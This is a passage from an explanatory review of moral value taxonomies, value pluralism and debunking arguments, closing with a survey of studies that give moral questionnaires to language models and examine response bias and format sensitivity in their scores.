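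Two of the paper's authors read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviors as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had picked out, and the three settled their disagreements by discussion. Of the 962 resulting observations, 961 presented the behavior as good. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk valued respect for property.

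This near-unanimity is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. The coders could count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Their category of reciprocity included both taking revenge and forgiving people who apologize, so a society that prized vengeance and one that prized mercy would both have counted as support for the theory. Curry and colleagues also hold that people condemn cooperation only when it gets in the way of some greater cooperation, which lets them explain away almost any exception. They explain the Chuuk thieves similarly, by saying that boldness outranked property.

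Coders found fairness in only 9 of the 60 societies, and property in 54. The low figure for fairness is mostly due to a narrow definition that covered dividing something to settle or prevent a dispute, but not sharing in general. Agreement on fairness was poor (.14, where 1 is perfect) because the third coder had at first counted general sharing too. Some values may also have been present but unreported, since the coders found more values in societies described in more paragraphs.

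The study did not record honesty, hard work, chastity, hospitality or generosity, although Curry and colleagues came across most of these in the same material. The results therefore suggest that the seven values are very widespread, but they cannot show that morality contains nothing else. (*Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* takes the opposite approach and derives its categories from the texts.)

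In a comment printed with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of corpses, and consider it wrong to punch a stranger. Curry and colleagues reply that sexual morality may be cooperation about sex. Their explanation that people condemn adultery out of anger at a broken contract is plausible, but their suggestion that people condemn bestiality because it marks a man as unable to attract a mate is far-fetched. Cooperation, like harm in Schein and Gray's theory, can be interpreted broadly enough to fit nearly any moral judgment.

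Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban raise a harder case, the ban on selling one's kidneys. The buyer and seller could both gain, yet many people think the sale is wrong, so here morality prevents cooperation. Curry and colleagues answer that rules evolved for old problems can misfire on new ones, such as organ transplants. This is a fair answer, but it means a rule can be moral without helping anyone cooperate.

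Societies that share all seven values may still rank them differently, and the study could not measure this. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

### A dictionary and 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the test to 256 societies by using a program to count words, much as researchers do with the Moral Foundations Dictionary. They built word lists for the seven values and applied them to 9,653 paragraphs that the archive indexes under ethics. The table shows the share of societies in which each method found each value.

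| Value | Human coders, 60 societies | Dictionary, same 60 | Dictionary, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The dictionary flags too many paragraphs. In the original 60 societies, it flagged 579 as about family values, but the human coders agreed with only 110 of these. The family list includes the word "clan", which is hard to avoid when describing some societies. Bravery is overcounted partly because its list also includes generosity. The program also doesn't distinguish praise from blame, so it measures whether a subject comes up, not whether people approve of it.

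Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably makes similar errors for the old and new societies, and that the seven values are therefore about equally common in both. This is reasonable, but a tool that produces so many false positives would also tend to make different societies look alike. In *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, Malik, Youk and colleagues have since built another dictionary from the judgments of many annotators.

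Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent counterexamples. The !Kung of southern Africa do not value fighting, and their heroes are healers. Some Pashtun encourage their children to steal from other houses. Alfano and colleagues think such cases show one value competing with another. That may explain the Pashtun case, since the Pashtun admire a daring thief's courage, but the !Kung seem not to share the ideal of the brave fighter.

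### Protecting and providing

In her model of moral motives, the psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman distinguishes six motives by whom the behavior is for and by whether it involves holding back from something bad or making an effort to do something good. She takes the second distinction from research on motivation.

| | Oneself | Another person | The group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect, by holding back | Self-restraint | Not harming | Social order |
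| Provide, by acting | Industriousness | Helping and fairness | Social justice |

A person can refrain from killing anyone but cannot help everyone who needs it, so prohibitions are stricter than duties to help, which leave people more freedom to choose whom they help. Grazyna Kochanska and colleagues found that young children obeyed an instruction not to touch an attractive toy more readily than an instruction to tidy up. This fits the distinction between prohibitions and duties to act, although tidying up is also more work, which may explain the result.

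The model includes self-discipline, which participants in the phone survey repeatedly mentioned, and industry, which Suhler and Churchland had suggested as a foundation. It also treats social justice as a concern for the group as a whole. If that is right, liberals have a group morality too, and they seemed to lack one partly because the five original foundations left out social justice. Atari and colleagues accept the criticism that the theory had neglected equality.

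### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked more broadly what people treat as guiding principles in their lives. He reasoned that values serve the needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive. In 1992 he published a list of ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism.

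Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, roughly in that order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighboring values, such as achievement and power, are easy to pursue together. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when someone who wants power over others also wants everyone to be equal. Researchers can test this arrangement. If it is right, people who care more than average about one value should also care more about its neighbors and less about the values opposite it, after correcting for how highly each person rates values in general.

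Schwartz's circle covers much more than morality. It includes stimulation, for example, and scoring low on that is not a moral failing. The moral categories are broad. Benevolence, for instance, includes being honest, helpful, forgiving and loyal to one's friends.

### A dozen values on five lists

The next table shows where twelve everyday values fit among the MFQ-2's six foundations and in the four alternative lists. Some placements are debatable. "None" means a list has no clear category for the value.

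| Everyday value | Moral foundations | Relational motives | Morality as cooperation | Model of moral motives | Schwartz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness to a stranger | Care | Unity, if the stranger counts as one of the group | None | Helping and fairness | Universalism |
| Loyalty to kin | Loyalty | Unity | Family | Helping or social order | Benevolence |
| Loyalty to country | Loyalty | Unity | Group loyalty | Social order | Security |
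| Returning favors | Unclear | Equality | Reciprocity | Helping and fairness | Security |
| Equality | Equality | Equality | Fairness | Social justice | Universalism |
| Reward for effort | Proportionality | Proportionality | Fairness | Helping and fairness | None |
| Respect for elders | Authority | Hierarchy | Respect | Social order | Conformity |
| Courage | None | None | Bravery | None | None |
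| Respect for property | None | Depends on the relationship | Property | Not harming | None |
| Honesty | None | None | None | Not harming | Benevolence |
| Purity | Purity | Unity | None | Social order | Tradition, in part |
| Freedom | None | None | None | None | Self-direction |

Only four of the twelve have a clear place on every list: loyalty to kin, loyalty to country, equality and respect for elders. Courage appears only in morality as cooperation, and freedom only in Schwartz's circle. Atari and Haidt write in their UK World Values Survey essay that they are exploring liberty and property as further domains, which would fill two gaps in their column. Honesty has no category of its own on any list, although it was the third most common concern in Hofmann and colleagues' phone survey.

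A single value on one list can cover three on another. Social order includes loyalty, authority and purity, and unity includes loyalty, purity and much of care. The lists also draw the lines between values in different places. Morality as cooperation divides loyalty into family and group but combines equality and proportionality, which Atari and colleagues deliberately separated, so merging values on either list would not produce the other.

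### How many values are there?

Which of two people invokes more moral values depends on the list used to count them. For example, if a priest praises patriotism, respect for elders and purity, and a herder praises courage, respect for property and returning favors, the priest has invoked three values and the herder at most one on the list of moral foundations. The herder has invoked more under the other two lists, with three values to the priest's two under morality as cooperation, and two to the priest's one under the model of moral motives.

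The length of each list also depends on how finely its author divides values. Curry's seven values are solutions to four problems, so he could have listed four values by counting the problems instead. In 2012, Schwartz and his colleagues divided the same circle of values into 19 instead of ten. Alfano and colleagues describe "moral molecules", which combine simpler values, and counting the molecules gives a much longer list than counting only their parts. Filial piety, for example, combines family and respect, and honor combines reciprocity and bravery.

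How universal a value seems also depends on how broadly it is defined. Coders found respect for property in 90 percent of the 60 societies, but those societies differed on who could own what, and some allowed slavery. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that narrower categories would have produced lower percentages.

Evidence can still show that some divisions are better than others. The weak correlation between equality and proportionality, for example, supported separating them. Curry and colleagues report that answers to their own questionnaire supported seven separate dimensions. But such statistics cannot show that a list is complete, just as the MFQ-1 could not reveal qeirat in Iran.

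A count of values is therefore informative only if the list is stated, as in "this sermon invokes four of the six moral foundations." Without the list, another researcher can't check the count. Anyone comparing two sermons has to use the same list for both, and can be more confident in the result if a different list gives the same order.

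## Does the variety of values people hold show that many values are correct?

Some of the societies in which Curry and colleagues found respect for property also allowed slavery. People can share a value and apply it terribly, so even a complete list of what people value would not show which values deserve respect. Philosophers who defend value pluralism, the claim that there are several basic values, have therefore mostly argued from hard choices rather than surveys.

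### Ross's list of duties

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross gave one of the clearest statements of value pluralism. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and then gets the chance to prevent a serious accident. Clearly he should break the promise. His contemporary G. E. Moore would have explained this by saying that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross thinks he has two duties, to keep promises and to relieve distress, and that the second is weightier in this case.

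To choose between these explanations, Ross supposes that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. On Moore's view the promiser ought to break it, but Ross doubts that anyone really believes this. A utilitarian can reply that broken promises also damage trust. But if keeping the promise adds 20 units by strengthening trust and breaking it removes 10, breaking it still produces more good, 1,021 units to 1,020, when its immediate benefit is 1,031. One extra unit still seems a poor reason to break a promise. Ross also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Keeping it can't affect anyone else's trust, yet he still seems obliged to keep it.

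Ross calls such considerations prima facie duties. A prima facie duty counts for or against an act, and would settle what to do if nothing else morally important were involved. His list covers keeping promises, making up for wrongs one has done, returning services, matching happiness to merit, helping others, improving oneself and not harming people. He doesn't claim the list is complete, and he thinks some entries share a common basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five basic duties.

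Neither authority nor purity is on Ross's list. Ross thinks citizens should obey the law partly out of gratitude for what their country has given them, partly because they have implicitly promised to, and partly because good laws benefit everyone. So a value pluralist can deny that authority is a basic value and need not accept the list in Moral Foundations Theory.

### Conflict, comparison and regret

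Isaiah Berlin was more interested in how values conflict than in listing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he thought liberty can conflict with equality, mercy with justice, and knowledge with happiness, even when nobody has misunderstood them. He also thought these values have no "common currency", so nobody can work out in the abstract how much liberty a given amount of equality is worth.

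The British philosopher Bernard Williams, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), rejected as "utterly baseless" the assumption that people can rationally weigh two values only by measuring both in terms of a third. When a town decides whether a handsome bridge is worth the extra money, for example, it weighs beauty against expense without converting both into something else.

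Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, made a similar point against the philosopher John Gray, who had treated values without a common scale as impossible to compare. Two things can be roughly on a par without being exactly equal. A reader may rank neither of two novelists above the other, and may still rank neither higher after learning that one of them also wrote another good short story. If she had thought them exactly equal, the story would have broken the tie.

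Williams and the philosopher Michael Stocker also argued that it can be rational to regret a right choice. Suppose the sister in the café ought to tell the police officer that her brother took the phone, and she does. She may still reasonably regret having let her brother down. But someone who takes a $20 bill instead of a $10 bill has nothing to regret, because the larger bill buys everything the smaller one would. If all values were amounts of one thing, moral choices should be like the choice between the bills. Ross had similarly written that people who rightly break a promise feel "compunction", though not shame, and think they should make it up to the other person.

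### Can one value explain the many?

Monists, who think there is only one basic value, reply that they can make sense of regret too. Thomas Hurka imagines a choice between five units of pleasure for one person and ten for another. The better option leaves the first person with nothing, and anyone who cares about him will be sorry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is not moral regret, because for such a monist only the amount of pleasure matters morally, and no other choice would have produced more. That is true, but Hurka may only need to explain why people feel as they do, and people may not distinguish sharply between feeling that they have wronged someone and feeling sorry for him.

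Monists can also explain why no amount of one good seems to make up for losing another. Even if pleasure is the only value, the tenth doughnut gives less pleasure than the first, so more doughnuts may stop adding pleasure long before they outweigh a friendship.

Finally, monists claim to explain more than pluralists do. A pluralist's list does not explain why its items are values, while a monist can say that they all contribute to well-being. Patricia Marino answers that an explanation with fewer principles is better only if it is true. "Well-being" may also name several things, such as pleasure, health and achievement, much as "harm" covers very different wrongs in Schein and Gray's theory.

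Regret and hard choices fit pluralism more naturally, but they do not refute monism. Pluralists and monists both appeal to what people think after reflecting on a difficult case, while psychologists who measure moral foundations usually record quick answers.

### From what people value to what matters

Value pluralism does not follow directly from psychology. People in many cultures respond to violations of purity and authority as moral wrongs, but this does not show that people ought to respect purity and authority. This is the gap between "is" and "ought" associated with the philosopher David Hume, and Juzaszek (2022), in *Haidt's Durkheimian Utilitarianism*, considers it a fundamental problem for anyone who wants to build an ethical theory on the moral foundations.

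The missing premise is that whatever people in many cultures treat as morally important really is morally important. Graham and colleagues do not assert this premise, and in this strong form it is hard to believe, since people in many cultures have treated enslaving outsiders as acceptable.

The word "moral" can describe how people react or what they have reason to do, so the difference between the two is easy to overlook. A blog post, *Jonathan Haidt’s six foundations of morality*, points out that Haidt counts authority and purity as moral, although Kant did not, and leaves other psychological traits off his list. Calling something a moral foundation is therefore partly a decision about how to use the word "moral", and it doesn't give anyone a reason to obey authorities or stay pure.

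Ross offers a weaker and more plausible premise. He calls the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people the data of ethics, as sense perceptions are the data of science. Both can mislead, so he would give up a conviction if it conflicts with others that hold up better on reflection. On this view, many people's concern for purity might be some evidence that purity matters.

The strength of the evidence depends on whose convictions count. In the 1993 study in Philadelphia and Brazil, students at elite universities condemned harmless offenses much less often than other participants did, so purity gets much less support if only educated people's convictions count. Education may help people think clearly about purity or make them insensitive to it, and the study cannot show which.

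### What Haidt concludes from his own theory

Haidt presents his psychological theories as purely descriptive, but he has also said what he thinks societies should do, in scattered remarks that Juzaszek collects. Haidt writes that he does not know which ethical theory is best for people's private lives, but he sees no compelling alternative to utilitarianism for diverse Western democracies. In this context, utilitarianism is the view that laws and policies should produce the greatest total good. He prefers the version that judges rules by their long-run results.

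Haidt calls his view "Durkheimian" utilitarianism, after the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, because he thinks people need to belong to close groups to flourish. People in a society that has lost its shared moral order may feel disconnected and useless, a condition Durkheim called anomie. If loyalty, authority and purity protect people from anomie, a utilitarian has a reason to support them. Haidt says only that a Durkheimian utilitarian would be "open to the possibility" that these values are crucial to a good society.

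Haidt therefore links psychology to ethics with the premise that societies should adopt the rules that make people's lives go best. But he also needs evidence that respect for authority, for example, does make lives go better. Researchers would have to compare how people fare under different moral systems, including the people at the bottom and those who don't fit in. Questionnaire scores don't measure this. The argument also supports respect for authority only as a means to better lives. If people could avoid anomie without deferring to anyone, the argument would give them no reason to defer.

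Haidt also calls himself a value pluralist, which is hard to combine with judging everything by a single total. Juzaszek tries to reconcile the two by treating the foundations as parts of well-being, so that a life without loyalty is worse in that respect, whatever else it contains. This would make loyalty valuable in itself. But the proposal is Juzaszek's reconstruction of Haidt's view, and it needs an argument that what humans evolved to care about is good for them.

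Although Haidt warns readers to beware of people who insist on "one true morality for all people, times, and places", he does not think all moralities are equally good. He says that some moral visions are better than others at creating humane societies, and that philosophical reflection on what makes a society good is still necessary.

### Do the origins of a value discredit it?

Learning where a moral intuition comes from can also make people trust it less. Philosophers call arguments that cast doubt on a belief by explaining its origin debunking arguments, and Ross gave an early one. The web page *sociology of morality* quotes him as saying that beliefs lose their authority if they turn out to have purely psychological, non-logical causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he also suggested that some of people's strongest repulsions may be relics of forgotten "totems and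 fetishes".

The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer later used debunking arguments against many common intuitions. Most people would pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene found that cases like the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. Singer argued in 2005 that people recoil from pushing the man because our ancestors knew violence only at close range. In his view, this history gives us no reason to think that killing someone with a push is worse than killing him with a switch.

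This argument seems easy to apply to purity. If the theorists are right, disgust evolved because it kept people away from disease. People would then feel disgust at some unfamiliar foods, sexual practices and strangers whether or not there was anything wrong with them, so their disgust would not be evidence of wrongdoing. There may still be other reasons to value purity.

But the same argument applies to care and fairness, which the theory traces to the advantages of protecting children and detecting cheaters. Natural selection would have favored both reactions even if suffering and cheating did not matter morally. Juzaszek therefore raises the objection against the foundations as a whole.

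Singer thinks that some moral judgments escape evolutionary debunking because they come from reason. The judgment that five deaths are worse than one, for example, does not seem to him to be a product of our evolutionary past. But this judgment assumes that death is bad, and a debunker can ask where that assumption comes from.

A better defense of care starts from one's own experience. A woman who burns her hand knows that the pain is bad for her without relying on a parental instinct, and she may see no reason why other people's pain should matter less. Her pain is bad for her even if, as a skeptic could point out, evolution made it feel that way. Fairness also has some independent support, because a person who gets less than everyone else can ask why, and sometimes nobody has a good answer. It is harder to think of a comparable argument for purity. But these arguments rely on reflection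 about pain and unequal treatment, and the evolutionary argument alone gives no reason to trust care more than purity.

Juzaszek suggests that Haidt could also reply that there are no moral truths outside human nature for our intuitions to miss. This reply would defend care and fairness, but also purity and authority. It might even defend hostility to outsiders, if that evolved along with loyalty.

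### Authoritarianism and the binding foundations

Other critics object to the traits associated with the binding foundations. In 2014 the psychologists Matthew Kugler, John Jost and Sharareh Noorbaloochi tried to explain the differences between liberals' and conservatives' moral intuitions with two traits. Authoritarianism is a readiness to submit to established authorities and to be harsh toward people who defy convention. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others.

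Kugler and his colleagues found that authoritarianism statistically accounted for conservatives' greater concern with loyalty, authority and purity, while lower social dominance accounted for liberals' greater concern with care and fairness. *Mapping the Connections between Politics and Morality* (2013) had reported a similar pattern. In Kugler's study, loyalty, authority and purity (the "binding" foundations) were also associated with more hostility between groups and more support for discrimination, while care and fairness were associated with less of both. The researchers suggested that these results might lead some people to question whether psychologists should call these preferences moral.

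However, the other traits of people who hold a value do not settle whether the value is valid. If people who prize honesty turned out to be unusually tactless, nobody would conclude that honesty is not a virtue. Similarly, finding that caring people are less prejudiced would not prove that care matters, because that argument assumes that prejudice is bad. The correlation between valuing authority and authoritarianism may also come partly from the wording of the questions, since agreeing that children should learn to respect authority is close to what authoritarianism scales measure.

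Kugler's results are more of a problem for Haidt's utilitarian defense. If loyalty and authority are good because of their effects, then any hostility and discrimination they cause count against them. Correlations among individuals cannot show that loyalty and authority cause either, but a utilitarian who wants to strengthen the binding foundations to prevent anomie should first find out whether they do.

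### How a pluralist can call a culture mistaken

Berlin rejected the relativist idea that if there are several genuine values, every culture's way of ranking them must be acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his typical relativist treats a disagreement about human sacrifice like a difference in taste between someone who likes black coffee and someone who likes white. Berlin thought that people can understand the values of very different cultures because all humans share enough of their nature, but that understanding a practice does not mean approving of it. He thought everyone should be able to agree that slavery and ritual murder are wrong.

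According to Rai and Fiske, Zahra al-Azzo's brother acted from unity when he murdered her. A pluralist can accept that family solidarity is a genuine value and still say that the family was wrong to put it above her life. A culture that taught people to rank these values that way would also be mistaken. The pluralist can say so without a common unit for measuring the values, just as anyone can know without one that a great novel is a greater achievement than a bad song.

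Berlin's own writings don't defend this position as well as they could. Critics have complained since the 1960s that his pluralism is really relativism, partly because he called values human creations but also insisted that they are objective. If a value is valid merely because people pursue it, a slaveholder's values are valid too. Berlin's other suggestion, that some values rest on what human beings need, gives a pluralist firmer grounds for criticizing such values. The pluralist must also hold that people can compare values in particular cases, though some of Berlin's more dramatic remarks seem to rule this out.

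A pluralist can also accept several different rankings of values. One country may accept high taxes for the sake of equality while another accepts more inequality for liberty, without either making a mistake. Egyptians and the Irish give purity very different weight, and they too may both be right, or one of them may be wrong. Counting how many people share each view would not settle it. Berlin admitted that only a minority of people had ever treated liberty as a leading ideal, but he still thought it a genuine value for everyone.

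## What do moral questionnaires show about language models?

Researchers have also given moral questionnaires and vignettes to language models. Many people now ask chatbots built on these models for advice, so the values their answers favor matter. Saying that a model endorses loyalty means only that its answers favor loyalty, not that it cares about anything.

Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2023. They gave the MFQ-1 to OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM and compared the answers with those of people in the United States, according to Andersen and Dichas (2026) in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*. Both models are long obsolete, and most models in the later studies have successors too, so each result describes particular systems at a particular time.

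### Twenty-one models judge 116 acts

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the moral foundations vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The most recent included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Each model rated 116 acts, one at a time, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Kirgis compared these ratings with Americans' average ratings, which Clifford and his colleagues published in 2015.

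On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less bad. American liberals differ from conservatives in much the same way. The models differed most from the Americans on loyalty, especially OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train their models to value. In one loyalty vignette, for example, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year, and what he tells them is presumably true.

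A general tendency to call things wrong can't explain this pattern, because it would have raised the ratings for every foundation. The vignettes also include odd but innocent acts, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone, and most models rated these at about 0. But a tendency to use the ends of the scale might explain part of the pattern. If people find the loyalty violations milder than the care violations, a model that exaggerates every difference will rate the loyalty violations too low and the care violations too high. Comparing only acts that people consider equally wrong would help to rule this out.

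Kirgis also found that larger and more capable models lay further from the human average, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues had found that larger models matched people's values more closely. The two studies used different generations of models and different questions, so both could be right. Kirgis's evidence for the trend is a chart that compresses all the ratings into two dimensions, with only two to six models per company. The human ratings were also ten years old by then, and Americans may have changed their minds about some of these acts.

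### Where models fall among 95,000 people

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They converted both sets of answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so they queried each model 150,000 times and recorded how much its answers varied.

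The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range or just outside it (the study describes the result both ways). On the study's measure, the two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from the country they most resembled. The human type closest to the models makes up about a tenth of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The study also lists 21 representative models individually, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The answers of 11 of these 21 varied less than those of any national population.

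About 92 percent of the distance between models and people came from a difference in their average scores. Response bias can also shift an average, so the distance alone does not show that the models hold unusual values.

### Changing the culture or the language

Other researchers have asked models to answer as people from a particular country would. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with the MFQ-2 and the 19 nations from Atari and colleagues' study. The six models were small and large versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, all open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Münker concludes that the models understate the moral differences between cultures and that larger versions are not consistently better.

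The study's details support this conclusion less well than its summary suggests. Münker wrongly lists liberty among the six MFQ-2 scales, but the appendix contains the correct 36 items, so the models probably answered the right questionnaire. A bigger problem is that Münker describes the reported distances as average differences between human and model answers, yet some exceed 4 points, the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5. Münker also writes that the assigned country usually made no significant difference, but in the full results it made one on at least 21 of the 36 items for five of the six models. Only the small Mistral model's answers hardly changed. It is unclear whether assigning a country made the models' answers more accurate.

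All but one of the models matched Japan worst. If that ranking is sound, the cause may be the suspected response bias in Japan's scores rather than anything unusual about Japanese values.

Andersen and Dichas gave a Norwegian version of the MFQ-1 to six small open-weight models and compared their answers with those of 1,282 Norwegians. On a scale from 6 to 36, Google's Gemma 4 E4B scored about 6 points higher than the Norwegians on care and fairness, and close to them on loyalty, authority and purity. Qwen3-14B scored 26.7 on purity, while the Norwegians averaged 20.0, so not all models give purity less weight than people do. Among the models that passed an attention check, a short instruction to answer as an adult Norwegian survey respondent reduced the gap from the Norwegian average by 44 to 77 percent.

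Other instructions can move the scores in almost any direction, so a score describes a model together with its instructions. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer the MFQ-1 while playing various characters. One character raised the scores for authority and purity, another raised those for loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered the scores for most foundations.

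Models' answers also depend on the language of the question. Andersen and Dichas cite a 2025 study by Meltem Aksoy, who gave the MFQ-2 to models in eight languages and found that their profiles changed with the language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on moral dilemmas in six languages and compared their answers with the majority view of people who had judged the same dilemmas in the same language. On an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

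The reasons differed less across languages than the verdicts did. Farid and colleagues found that the explanations from their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, were based mainly on consequences in every language except Hindi, where they were based mainly on duty. They conclude that changing the language alters a model's judgments without making them reflect the values of that language's speakers. Weak language skills could also explain some of the gap. The model's explanations were shorter in Hindi, and a model with a poor grasp of Hindi will often give different judgments from Hindi speakers, whatever values it has.

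### Do the answers survive a change of format?

Scores are informative only if they stay roughly the same after trivial changes to the questions. Researchers had reported that GPT models, like people, preferred to save more lives and to save humans over animals. When others changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of these preferences reversed, as Lin (2027) describes in *From Prompts to Constructs*.

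*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models, including versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen and Gemini 2.5, on three questionnaires, including the MFQ-1. The researchers changed the questions in three ways and counted how many answers stayed exactly the same.

| Change to the MFQ-1 | Share of answers unchanged, lowest to highest model |
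|---|---|
| Rewording each item | 41% to 85% |
| Listing the answer options in reverse order | 40% to 72% |
| Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon | 61% to 97% |

The researchers also gave both wordings to 144 Americans. Most models were about as consistent as the people were, which makes the results for rewording less alarming.

Reversing the answer options is a cleaner test because it doesn't change their meaning. Llama 3.1 8B kept 88 percent of its answers when only the punctuation changed and 40 percent when the options were reversed. Random variation between runs can't explain the result. Even a move from "moderately agree" to "strongly agree" on the six-point scale counts as a change, so a model's average scores may shift less than these figures suggest. Still, if a model answers differently when "strongly agree" comes first, its answers partly depend on the order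 of the options.

### Do the scores predict the advice a model gives?

Jung and colleagues also checked whether models that score high on a foundation give advice in line with it. They gave the models 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work to a manager. GPT-4o, which was not one of the models tested, judged whether each piece of advice favored the relevant foundation. Its judgments matched human ones in 88 percent of a sample of 100.

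For all five foundations, the correlation between the questionnaire score and the advice was weak or negative. The researchers conclude that the scores do not reflect how models behave.

This is a serious warning, but the advice measure also has problems. The models hardly differed in the advice they gave. For example, the share of advice that favored fairness ranged only from 59 to 71 percent across models, and a single model's share typically varied by several points between runs. When models are this similar, even a perfect questionnaire could not predict well how their advice would rank.

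Some of the scoring is also debatable. In one care dilemma, a man's gentle dog has bitten a child, and he wonders whether to have it put down. Advice to spare the dog counted against care, although the MFQ-1 includes an item about hurting defenseless animals.

People's general moral values also predict their everyday behavior poorly, so a weak link between scores and conduct is not unique to models. But researchers have independent evidence, such as differences between religious groups, that the questionnaires measure something in people. They need similar evidence for a model before they interpret its score.

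### Separating a value from a habit of agreeing

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) set out to measure how much of a model's score is response bias. Their method requires both forward-keyed items and reverse-keyed items, where agreement lowers the score.

On a scale from 1 to 5, let T be a respondent's real position on a trait and b the respondent's response bias, which is positive for a habit of giving high answers and negative for a habit of giving low ones. Leaving out random noise, their formula gives:

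- answer to a forward-keyed item = T + b
- answer to a reverse-keyed item = (6 − T) + b

Suppose a respondent's real position on care is 4 and their bias is 1. They will answer 4 + 1 = 5 to a forward-keyed item and 2 + 1 = 3 to a reverse-keyed one.

A researcher can calculate both the real position and the bias from these answers. Half the difference between them is 1, and adding that to the midpoint of 3 gives the real position, 4. Half their sum is 4, and subtracting the midpoint gives the bias, 1. With only the forward-keyed item, the researcher would have recorded a 5 for care. A model that answers 4 to both items has a position of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

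The same logic applies to a group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who give high answers to the forward-keyed items will give low answers to the reverse-keyed ones, so the two sets of answers will be negatively correlated. If respondents differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and used existing answers from 20,993 people. Across five personality traits, the correlations ranged from -.69 to -.82 among people and from +.61 to +.81 among models. Adding 1 to the correlation and dividing by 2 gives the share of the differences that comes from bias. For neuroticism, that share is (1 − .82) / 2, or 9 percent, among people and (1 + .68) / 2, or 84 percent, among models. Across the traits, it ranged from 9 to 16 percent for people and from 81 to 90 percent for models.

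These percentages describe the differences between models, not the content of any one model's answers. If models hardly differ in a trait, even a modest bias will account for most of the differences in their answers.

The sample also leaned toward small models. Of the 56, 46 were open-weight models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and five gave the same answer to every item. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok 4.2, averaged about half the bias of the open-weight ones. Their bias matched the typical person's on two of the five personality traits and was roughly twice as large on two others.

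Some models leaned toward high answers and others toward low ones, so training models to please their users cannot fully explain these leanings. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a study by Braun in which models leaned toward "No" in English, whereas people tend toward agreement.

### A model that answers 4 to everything

Response bias can make a language model's values look broader than they are. A model that answers 4 to all 36 items of the MFQ-2 scores 4 on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. It appears to endorse all six foundations strongly and equally, although it might have given the same answers to questions unrelated to morality.

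A smaller bias can also distort the count. Suppose a model's real positions are 4.5 on care, 4 on equality and proportionality, and 2.5 on loyalty, authority and purity. If a score above 3 counts as endorsing a foundation, the model endorses three. The table shows the effect of a one-point bias in either direction, with scores capped at 5.

| Foundation | No bias | Bias of +1 | Bias of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
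| Care | 4.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Equality | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Proportionality | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Loyalty | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Authority | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Purity | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Foundations endorsed | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The same values can therefore look very broad or very narrow. This problem is usually small in people, because response bias explains little of the variation between them, at least on personality scales.

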